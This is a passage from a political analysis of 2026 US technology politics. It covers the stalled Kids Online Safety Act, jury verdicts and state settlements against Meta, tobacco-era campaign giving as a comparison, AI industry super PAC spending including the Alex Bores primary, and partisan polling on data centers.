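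In June, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, Trump's aides were negotiating a deal for Congress to pass KOSA and other online safety bills and block state AI laws. Blackburn reportedly led the Senate talks. Such a deal could win votes for KOSA from legislators who care mostly about AI companies' freedom. It would also force Democrats who support KOSA to choose between protecting children on social media and letting states regulate AI.

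By early December 2026 the Senate still hadn't voted on its bill. Blumenthal hoped it might pass as part of another measure, and some people saw the annual defense bill as a possibility. But Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) explains that Congress had only about three working weeks left. If the bill doesn't pass by the end of the year, it has to start again in committee in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Blumenthal expects to be in a stronger position then, but his Republican partner, Blackburn, is leaving the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

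### What juries and attorneys general achieved

While Congress argued, lawyers brought thousands of cases against the platforms. Users sued over their own injuries, school districts over the cost of dealing with students' problems, and states over deception and harm to the public. In most cases, the plaintiffs tried to avoid Section 230 by blaming features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than particular posts.

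In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) divides the award into $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict and held that Section 230 didn't bar the claims, according to Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, and Meta said the plaintiff was trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

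The amount is tiny for Meta, but lawyers chose the case to test how juries would react to more than 3,300 similar lawsuits in California. A second trial, over claims by two teenagers, ended in settlements in early November. A rural Kentucky school district settled with all the companies for $27 million.

New Mexico won much larger sums. In March its Democratic attorney general, Raúl Torrez, persuaded a jury that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms for young users, and the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal idea traditionally used against polluters, and added $567 million. He also ordered changes such as monthly limits on teenagers' use and stronger safeguards on Meta's AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

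Biedscheid concluded that he couldn't order everything Torrez wanted. He repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons not to make Meta change its algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). The Los Angeles judge had allowed a jury to award damages despite Section 230, so higher courts may have to decide how far the law protects a platform's design.

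Most states sued Meta too. In 2023, 29 states brought a joint federal case, and nine other attorneys general filed suits in their own states, as The Iola Register's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement in landmark social media trial* reports. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey represented the 29 states when the trial began in August 2026. Eight days later, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify, the company settled for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. A federal judge approved the deal within hours.

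California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as participants. Meta agreed to:

- a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift
- a default block between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no notifications during school hours
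- no display of "likes" to minors
- a feed that doesn't use an algorithm to target them, if they choose it
- an independent auditor who can report concerns to the attorneys general.

About $5 billion of the money depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting similar terms, and Meta has publicly urged them to do so. Meta would benefit, since teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. Even the full payment would average about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. In WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, called it "hardly a body blow", but she thought some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation.

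New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement and continued their own cases. In October, New Mexico won a separate trial over data privacy, and the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials*. Meta said it would appeal that decision too. The penalty is larger than the other states' combined settlement, but New Mexico may wait years for the money.

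The attorneys general who settled were less divided by party than those who had considered Purdue's offer in 2019. The holdouts also came from both parties, with a Democrat in New Mexico and a Republican in Florida. One reason may be that the settlement mostly limits when and how teenagers use the platforms. A two-hour limit applies equally to teenagers who watch conservative videos and those who watch progressive ones, and the attorneys general didn't have to agree on which posts Meta should remove.

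In November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate's version of KOSA. Many of them had just won rules from Meta that Congress had failed to write. But according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*, they argued that a settlement with one company couldn't protect children across the whole industry.

### Why some bills passed and others didn't

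One explanation is that left and right can pass a law against a harm they both recognize but disagree when a law targets the companies' power in general. Another is that lobbyists and party leaders decide which bills get a vote, whatever the bills are about.

| Bill | What it targeted | Votes | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA | Websites that promote prostitution or help sex traffickers | House 388–25, Senate 97–2 | Law since 2018 |
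| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Large platforms that favor their own products | Senate committee 16–6 | Died without a floor vote in 2022 |
| Merger fees and state antitrust cases | Enforcement against large companies | House 242–184 | Law since 2022, as part of a spending bill |
| KOSA, 2024 version | Platform designs that harm minors | Senate 91–3 | Died without a House vote |
| Take It Down Act | Sexual images published without consent | House 409–2, Senate without objection | Law since 2025 |
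| KIDS Act | Harms to minors, without a duty of care | House 267–117 | No Senate vote |
| KOSA, 2026 version | Platform designs that harm minors | Approved by Senate committee | No floor vote |

The idea that bills pass when both parties agree on the harm fits FOSTA, the Take It Down Act and the failed antitrust bill. It doesn't fit KOSA, because hardly anyone in Congress denies that social media can harm children. A law's wording may matter more than agreement on the harm. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform can generally see whether a victim has reported an intimate image and whether 48 hours have passed. Under KOSA, officials and courts would have to decide what reasonable care means, and each party would have to trust the other with that decision. The measures on merger fees and state cases also weaken the explanation, because they became law even though they concerned corporate power,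 but they were modest.

The evidence for lobbying is also strong. Congress passed its two clearest laws on specific harms, FOSTA and the Take It Down Act, after much of the industry had agreed to them. The main internet trade group dropped its opposition to FOSTA after changes to the text, and large companies supported the Take It Down Act. Meta has spent $10 million on television ads promoting its accounts for teenagers. CBS News cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta also gave about $10 million to a nonprofit aligned with Trump, one of many signs that technology executives have moved toward him. A photograph published with Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg visiting the office of John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, on March 26, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. The visit proves that Zuckerberg has access to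 Thune, but it does not show whether he changed Thune's mind.

But the companies didn't always want the same thing. Apple supports KOSA, and Meta wants app stores to handle parental approval of downloads, which would move some of the work to Apple and Google. About 70 groups, including nonprofits as well as corporations, lobbied senators. TikTok fought hard against a 2024 law that ordered its Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban, and lost by wide margins. However, TikTok's opponents could accuse it of serving a foreign adversary, and its American competitors stood to gain.

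Party leaders probably had the most influence on when bills stopped. Schumer kept the antitrust bill off the floor, and Johnson did the same with KOSA in 2024. Paul's objection in September 2026 ruled out only the quickest route to passing KOSA. Thune could still have scheduled a normal debate, and if even two thirds of the senators who voted for KOSA in 2024 still supported it, they would have had the 60 votes to overcome Paul. Other bills were competing for the Senate's time, so Thune's decision not to schedule a debate doesn't prove he was protecting Meta. But a bill that almost everyone says they support can still wait for years if no leader expects to lose voters by delaying it.

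The two explanations also work together. Johnson could delay KOSA more easily because he could point to a real worry about free speech. Companies that want to stop a bill have reason to encourage such worries. Delaying the Take It Down Act would have been much harder, since few voters would accept an argument for leaving a teenager's nude picture online.

This suggests that a rule about chatbots and children has better prospects than a law to limit AI companies' power. The House included rules for AI chatbots in the KIDS Act, and Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep its chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with children in New Mexico. A law that required AI companies to prevent "misinformation" or "bias" would revive the quarrel over Section 230, because Republicans and Democrats would again suspect each other of wanting to control what people can read.

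The new Congress will be a better test. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and a large majority in the House, so Blumenthal will no longer depend on Johnson or Thune to schedule a vote. If the Senate's version of KOSA then passes easily with Republican support, the old leaders were probably the main obstacle. If Democrats split over Markey's concerns, or Republicans who voted for the bill in 2024 turn against it, disagreement about the duty of care mattered more than who controlled the calendar.

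## Which party do attacked industries turn to?

Companies under attack can give money to both parties, but the pessimists expect them to turn to only one for protection. Campaign finance records can help test this if they also cover the years before the attack, since an industry that gives mostly to Republicans may have done so long before anyone cast it as a villain.

### Tobacco money before and after Clinton's proposal

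Tobacco is the clearest test because a Democratic president led the attack. In February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced that his agency was seriously considering regulating tobacco. The next year, President Clinton and the FDA proposed to reduce smoking among children by limiting how tobacco was marketed and sold.

Tobacco companies then had two main ways to give. Their political action committees (PACs) could give limited sums to candidates, and the companies themselves could give the parties unlimited "soft money," a practice Congress banned in 2002.

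The PAC gifts fit the pessimists' account well. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Studies Find Record Tobacco Industry Giving to Congress* (1996) cites research by Common Cause, a group that monitors money in politics. In 1993 tobacco PACs gave about $422,000 to Republicans and $477,000 to Democrats. In 1995 they gave $841,000 to Republicans and $281,000 to Democrats, so the Republican share rose from 47% to 75%. Matthew Myers, the campaign's general counsel, said tobacco giving had been "relatively balanced" until the industry chose to make the issue partisan.

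But the companies' soft money favored Republicans well before Clinton took office. Public Citizen's *Tobacco Money, Tobacco People, Tobacco Policies* reports that Republicans received $448,000 in 1988 and Democrats $38,000. In the first half of 1992, Republicans received $1.34 million and Democrats $731,000.

| Period | Republican share of soft money | Republican share of PAC gifts |
|---|---|---|
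| 1988 | 92% | – |
| First half of 1992 | 65% | – |
| 1993 | – | 47% |
| 1995 | 82% | 75% |
| 1997 | 83% | – |
| 2001–02 | – | 77% |

Public Citizen's *Campaign Cash at Work* gives the 1997 share, and Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Industry Gave More Than $9.4…* gives the last. The companies seem to have preferred the Republican Party throughout while keeping individual Democrats friendly. Democrats controlled the House for nearly all of the decade from 1986 to 1995, and the five House members from outside the tobacco states who took the most tobacco money in that period were all Democrats, including Richard Gephardt and John Dingell.

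That control ended when Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994, nine months after Kessler's announcement. Business donors in general then shifted toward Republicans. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Office Seekers Pull In Record $1.6 Billion*, they had been giving the two parties' candidates roughly equal sums, but Republicans pressed them to stop funding Democrats and were ahead by two to one in 1996. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, gave 78% of its contributions to Republicans. If tobacco PACs had only matched that two-to-one split, their Republican share would have risen by about 20 points instead of 28. On this rough comparison, the attack explains less than a third of the shift.

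The election also changed who represented tobacco farmers. Over the decade to 1995, four of the five House members from tobacco states who took the most industry money were Democrats. In 1995 alone, four of the top five were Republicans, and two of them, David Funderburk of North Carolina and Ed Whitfield of Kentucky, were new to Congress.

California's record helps show whether the tobacco industry shifted toward Republicans because it was under attack or because they had gained power. Republicans' share of tobacco money there was 41% in 1991–92, 45% in 1993–94 and 56% in 1995 and early 1996, according to *Shifting Allegiances*. Those figures are consistent with an industry that gives to whoever is in power, but Republicans still got 81% in 1997–98, when Democrats controlled both houses of the legislature. In *Turning the Tide*, Sheryl Magzamen and Stanton Glantz of the University of California,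 San Francisco, call this a break with the old pattern. Glantz is a longtime critic of the industry, but the figures don't depend on his opinion. California's Republican governor could still veto bills, which gave the industry a reason to fund his party, but he had also been governor in 1991–92, when Republicans got less than half.

In Washington State, Republicans' share of tobacco money rose from 47% in 1989–90 to 60% in 1991–92, before Clinton was president, and reached 83% by 1996. The attack therefore probably strengthened a shift that other causes had started.

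### How the McCain bill failed

In 1998 the Senate considered a bill sponsored by John McCain, an Arizona Republican, that would have given the FDA authority over tobacco and penalized companies if teenage smoking didn't fall far enough. It would also have barred companies from using human, animal or cartoon images in their advertising. In early April the Commerce Committee approved it 19 to 1, and both parties expected it to pass. On April 8 the chairman of RJR Nabisco, which owned Camel, pulled out of negotiations with Congress and predicted that he and his fellow executives would kill the bill.

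On June 17 a motion to end debate on the tobacco bill got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed (Voteview, *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 459*). It was supported by 43 Democrats and 14 Republicans (World Socialist Web Site, 1998), or 96% of the Democrats who voted and 26% of the Republicans. The two Democrats who voted no were Charles Robb of Virginia and Wendell Ford of Kentucky (California Healthline, *Parliamentary Move Finally Kills Senate Bill*). Both came from tobacco states, and Ford had also negotiated the weak alcohol label ten years earlier. The bill had become a partisan fight within about ten weeks of a nearly unanimous committee vote.

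Tobacco money may have helped cause this. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Strong Link Shown Between Senate…* found that senators who consistently voted against the bill had taken far more from the industry than the bill's supporters had. This doesn't prove that the money changed votes, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, alleged that Senator Mitch McConnell told Republican colleagues that tobacco companies had promised an advertising campaign to support those who voted against ending debate (FEC, 1998). If the allegation is true, the companies were offering to help politicians who protected them, as the pessimists' account predicts.

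But Republicans had other reasons to oppose the bill. They told Hoff (1998), in *Tobacco Bill's Defeat Leaves K-12 Plans Uncertain*, that amendments had made it too costly and bureaucratic. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*, conservatives had themselves insisted on adding antidrug programs and a tax cut for married couples, then complained about the cost. The Senate had also removed limits on the tobacco companies' legal liability, which gave the companies less reason to accept the bill.

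The Republican leader, Trent Lott, decided when to drop the bill. Time suggested that the coming midterm elections influenced him, because turnout would depend on social conservatives and business supporters, and the wider public wasn't paying much attention. Party leaders can more easily drop a bill against a hated industry when most of the people who hate the industry won't vote on the issue.

The companies' allies in the Senate couldn't protect them from the states. That November, the attorneys general of 46 states settled with the largest cigarette makers for about $206 billion over 25 years. Congress didn't give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009, when Democrats held both chambers and the presidency. By then the industry was also divided, with Philip Morris supporting the law and some of its rivals opposing it.

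### Why alcohol and Purdue are different

The alcohol industry still donates to both parties. One likely reason is that neither party's leaders took up the attack on it. Senators from both parties protected the industry, so it had little to gain by choosing one party.

Purdue Pharma donated to both the Republican and Democratic attorneys general associations. It gave more to the Republican one, but this is weak evidence that being attacked pushed it toward Republicans, because they were already more reluctant to sue corporations. Purdue needed support from the officials who could sue it, whatever their party. Most of them sued anyway, so its donations to either side did little to protect it.

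Three industries are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that companies move toward one party when the other party's leaders make regulating them official policy. A hostile campaign alone may only lead companies to give money to both parties.

### Technology executives and Trump

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, did change sides. Andreessen had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, but in July 2024 both men announced that they would support Trump, complaining about the Biden administration's treatment of start-ups, cryptocurrency and AI. They were reacting to regulators and tax proposals, so a Democratic administration's policy mattered more than public dislike, as it had with tobacco.

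Other executives waited until Trump had won. Meta, Amazon and OpenAI's Sam Altman each gave $1 million to his inauguration, which suggests they wanted to get along with whoever held power.

The donations for the 2026 elections lean heavily Republican. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas. It also reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, "mainly to Republicans", and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $50 million, "primarily" to Republican campaigns.

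Musk owns the AI company xAI, but he also makes cars and rockets and has strong opinions about immigration, so treating all his donations as AI money would be misleading. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future, and the Brockmans gave it $25 million. Their totals probably include these gifts. If so, 43% of Andreessen and Horowitz's total and half of the Brockmans' went to a network that supports candidates of both parties.

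The companies have also dealt directly with Trump. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

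The accord is weak evidence that the industry has become Republican. Any company that needs export licenses, government contracts and permits has a reason to sign when the president asks. Anthropic signed too, although it funds the other side of the industry's fight over regulation.

### Two networks with an arm in each party

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to spend about $100 million. It wanted light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Fortune (2025) noted that it shared the aims of David Sacks, then Trump's main AI adviser, but would support friendly Democrats as well as Republicans.

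The network copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to defeat critics and reward allies in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main super PAC that collects money and passes it to two others, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. A nonprofit, Build American AI, can run advertisements about issues without naming its donors. The network's two leaders are Zac Moffatt, who comes from Republican politics, and Josh Vlasto, who comes from Democratic politics. By July 2026 the main super PAC had sent Think Big and American Mission $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

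Having two arms lets the network tell each party's voters what they want to hear. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of the network's first advertisements called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "Trump conservative" and mentioned AI only as "American technology investment". The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) says the network planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy. An industry can therefore avoid attaching itself to either party while paying for advertisements that make each party's voters more partisan.

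The AI super PAC supported candidates from both parties. In the spring of 2026, the three who had benefited most from its spending were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026). It spent $1.4 million on former Illinois congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, also of Illinois, and $982,000 on Ritchie Torres of New York. It also supported Trump's chosen Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026).

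The rival network, Public First, has the same two-party design but wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic bars the use of its money for elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself. Anthropic's condition may matter less than it seems, because a group that can pay its other bills with restricted money has more unrestricted money left for campaigns.

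Public First supported Democrats such as Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, and Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. So a Republican who wants AI rules can get money from one part of the industry to withstand opposition from another.

### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks' most expensive fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state Assembly member and former employee of the software company Palantir, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. He was running for an open seat in New York's 12th congressional district, where the Democratic nominee almost always wins.

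In November 2025 Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Weigel observed that Bores hadn't been close to leading the race, and that having such a rich enemy boosted his campaign. Think Big eventually spent about $8.15 million against him. AI safety donors then came to his defense.

| Who spent the money | Aim | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | $8.15 million |
| Super PACs with ties to Anthropic | Elect Bores | $19.26 million |
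| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | Elect Micah Lasher | $10 million |

The first two figures come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and the third from NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Other accounts give lower totals because they count fewer groups. Sledge finds that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would make Public First's share about $13 million. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts that share at about $15 million.

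On June 23, Lasher beat Bores by 39.1% to 35.0%. Leading the Future could claim that it had made an example of a legislator who regulated AI, even though Bores's allies in the AI industry had spent more than twice as much as his opponents there. Bloomberg's money almost made up the difference, and Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the $8 million may have helped defeat Bores without winning the industry an ally in Congress.

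Both candidates and nearly all the voters were Democrats, so party loyalty couldn't decide the race. The money still made AI more partisan. Democrats could describe Bores's enemies as Trump donors interfering in a Democratic primary, and Bores blamed his defeat on AI "oligarchs". A Democratic politician who sees this may worry both about attracting $8 million in hostile advertising and about what her own voters will think if Think Big supports her.

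The primary hurt Leading the Future too. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman canceled a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, said in October that he wouldn't give again and started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune (2026) that the race was exceptional. By late June it was the only race in which the two sides had fought over the same seat.

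### What the published totals count

News reports about AI money give totals that differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $125 million | What Leading the Future said it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised in late 2025 |
| $50.8 million | What its super PACs reported to the FEC for 2025 |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
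| More than $63 million | Public First's spending, by its own count |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats |

The first figure comes from NOTUS (2026) and the second from Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The gap of about $74 million probably consists of gifts to nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, and perhaps pledges that donors hadn't yet paid. In early 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave the super PAC another $25 million (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026)). That brought the disclosed total to about $76 million, close to the "more than $75 million" that newmoney's *Γιατί το super PAC της AI δεν καταφέρνει να επηρεάσει την πολιτική* (2026) reported before the election.

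Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about $75 million of Leading the Future's money. People who call the group "the AI industry" are therefore describing something funded mostly by three households.

The network ended the election with just over $20 million, so it must have spent about $55 million, close to the $54 million that NDTV Profit reported. It spent $27.38 million of that on congressional primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, and about $10 million on the general election for Congress, according to Stan. The remaining $17 million or so would have to cover state races, staff and other costs. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship.

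Sledge's analysis of FEC records is the best check on how the networks used their money. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to general election races that either party might win. Leading the Future mostly chose safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race came later, when it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who lost. But FEC records don't easily show who finally received the more than $30 million that Leading the Future sent through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this arrangement breaks disclosure rules.

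The records also show no clean split between the parties. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, found that by March 6 AI-linked groups had spent $9 million supporting Republicans and $4.9 million supporting Democrats, so 65% of the total supported Republicans. That count includes Public First and Meta's super PACs, and it covers only the first primaries. Before the general election, Leading the Future announced support for four Democrats and four Republicans at once.

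### One party or a divided industry

The AI industry has divided over regulation more than it has moved to one party. The donors behind Leading the Future favor Republicans in their own giving, but the network they built funds both parties. Anthropic and its allies also fund both parties, but want different laws. Several large companies stayed out of this fight. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft give to candidates of both parties through ordinary corporate PACs, and Meta planned to put $65 million into state politics, mainly to stop new AI rules.

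This only partly fits the pessimists' account. Supporters of an AI bill in either party can find money inside the industry. Tobacco companies disagreed about some things in the 1990s, but none gave millions to a group that wanted stricter regulation of cigarettes. Leading the Future also has reason to want Democratic allies, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

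The network is less certain to keep those allies. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project told MarketWatch that candidates no longer want its support, as newmoney reported. Hauser is a critic of corporate influence, but Conway's departure is consistent with his claim. If Democrats refuse the network's money because it comes from Trump's donors, the network will become mostly Republican, whatever its founders intended. In California, tobacco companies gave even more to Republicans when Democrats were in charge, and AI donors could do the same if Democratic leaders adopt strict regulation.

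Politicians who take the money don't always follow the donors' wishes, either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations after accepting Leading the Future's help. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids". But the network may not need many politicians to side with it. After the election its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition because of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Under that rule, donors who want no law at all need only 41 senators, from either party, to block a bill.

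## What Republicans and Democrats hold against AI companies

Senators who block AI laws for their donors still have to win elections, and by the summer of 2026 most voters in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In most polls, majorities of both parties also opposed new data centers near them. But Democrats were more hostile than Republicans on nearly every question, and a person who opposes a nearby data center may not object to the company that trains a model there.

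### The party gap in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adult citizens. The research firm SSRS asked them about both AI and data centers between June 16 and July 19.

Other pollsters asked narrower questions. Gallup's March poll, which found 71% of Americans against local AI data centers, also recorded how strongly people felt, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in early April for *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Public First's July poll for POLITICO asked about data centers within three miles of people's homes, and the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* breaks down the results by 2024 vote. The Republican pollster Cygnal surveyed 1,500 likely voters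 on August 6 and 7 for its *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2026).

| Pollster and month | Opinion | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 80% | 22 points |
| Annenberg, June–July | Opposes new data centers in their area | 54% | 69% | 15 points |
| Gallup, March | Opposes AI data centers in their area | 63% | 75% | 12 points |
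| Gallup, March | Strongly opposes them | 39% | 56% | 17 points |
| Change Research, April | Opposes data centers in their local area | 53–55% | 73–76% | About 20 points |
| Public First, July | Opposes a data center within three miles of home | 33% (Trump voters) | 53% (Harris voters) | 20 points |
| Cygnal, August | Companies should have to guarantee access to digital products people have paid for | 74% | 73% | 1 point |

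The levels differ partly because the polls offered different answer options. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. In Public First's poll, only a third of Trump voters were opposed, and about as many (34%) were in favor.

The gap on regulation may partly reflect who runs the government. Saying that the government has done too little means criticizing Trump's administration, which is probably easier for Democrats than for Republicans. Cygnal avoided this problem in its question about films, games and software by asking what companies should have to do. It also gave people the argument for each side before they answered, and the parties still agreed almost exactly. So Republicans don't object to every rule for technology companies, and the wording of a question about AI could widen or narrow the gap considerably.

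Distrust of the industry's leaders must be common in both parties. Teirstein and Yoder's article in Grist cites a survey in which 7% of voters trusted tech chief executives to make decisions that affect their lives. About 38% of the voters in Cygnal's sample belonged to each party. If the survey cited in Grist had the same split, and every voter who trusted the executives belonged to one party, only about 18% of that party's voters would have trusted them.

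Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. In a May 2026 poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 38% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 37% trusted Republicans more. The parties tied at 38% on data centers.

### The fall in Republican support

The New Republic reports that Republicans' net support for data centers in their own communities (the percentage in favor minus the percentage opposed) fell from +36 in July 2025 to −30 in August 2026, a drop of 66 points in 13 months. But the article credits the figures only to "Renshaw", without a pollster, a sample or a question, so they remain untraced. In October, CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) gave the same 30-point margin for the public as a whole. That may be a coincidence, or someone may have confused the figure for Republicans with the figure for the whole public.

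A fall of that size is believable. Among all voters in Change Research's surveys, net support for local data centers also dropped over 13 months, from +25 in March 2025 to about −40 in April 2026. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in a July survey of 1,100 likely voters.

The endpoint of −30 is harder to confirm, because polls of Republicans from the same summer disagree. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters between August 8 and 13 for the energy news outlet Heatmap. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) gives net support in that poll as −43 among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats. But Trump voters were almost evenly divided in Public First's July poll, and in an August survey of 1,200 registered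 voters in Texas by the Texas Politics Project (2026), 45% of Republicans supported local data centers and 43% opposed them.

The starting point of +36 also looks rather high. Navigator Research put Republicans at +15 in a poll taken when most Americans had heard little about data centers. Republicans clearly turned against local data centers, but the exact size of the change is too uncertain to rely on.

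Republican voters' growing opposition to data centers didn't bring the parties together, because Democratic opposition grew too. According to BTW Media, Public First found in January 2026 that 33% of Harris voters and 26% of Trump voters opposed a nearby data center. By July the shares were 53% and 33%, so the gap had grown from 7 points to 20. Change Research's figures suggest the gap changed less. Republican-leaning voters were 23 points more likely than Democratic-leaning ones to support a local data center in December 2025, and Democrats were about 20 points more likely than Republicans to oppose one in April. Even so, politicians in Republican districts now have much more reason to fear data centers.

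Support for building data centers anywhere in the country fell about as far as local support did. In Change Research's surveys, net support among all voters fell from +51 in March 2025 to about −17 in April 2026. Cygnal covered a shorter period and asked whether new data centers would have a positive or negative impact on the country; net opinion among Republicans fell from +4 in May to −1 in August. In the same August survey, 65% of conservatives said they disliked liberals, and 66% of liberals said they disliked conservatives.

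Republicans have changed their minds about local data centers partly because more of them now live near one. Cleanview's *Data Center Development Is Booming in States That Voted For Trump* reports that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, 56% of data center capacity was in states that Harris would later win by at least five points. But 60% of the capacity now under construction is in states that Trump won by at least five. Developers like those states' cheap electricity, quick permits and empty land. Heatmap found that rural Republicans resisted data centers in their communities more than urban Republicans did.

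An analysis by The Economist, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*, supports this explanation. It matched almost 150,000 respondents from the weekly Economist/YouGov survey with their nearest data center. Up to May 2026, people who lived within two kilometers of a data center planned to vote much like others with similar demographics. After that, the Democratic share rose from 54% to 61% among those neighbors and from 53% to 55% nationwide. Among Trump's 2024 voters, 17% of the neighbors and 6% of the rest said they would vote for a Democrat.

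Cygnal found nearly the opposite, with opposition growing most among suburban women and Midwesterners rather than the people closest to construction. But Cygnal asked about the effect on the whole country, whereas The Economist looked at how people planned to vote. People who live beside a data center may have disliked it for years and only recently decided to vote on the issue.

### Whether Republicans follow Trump

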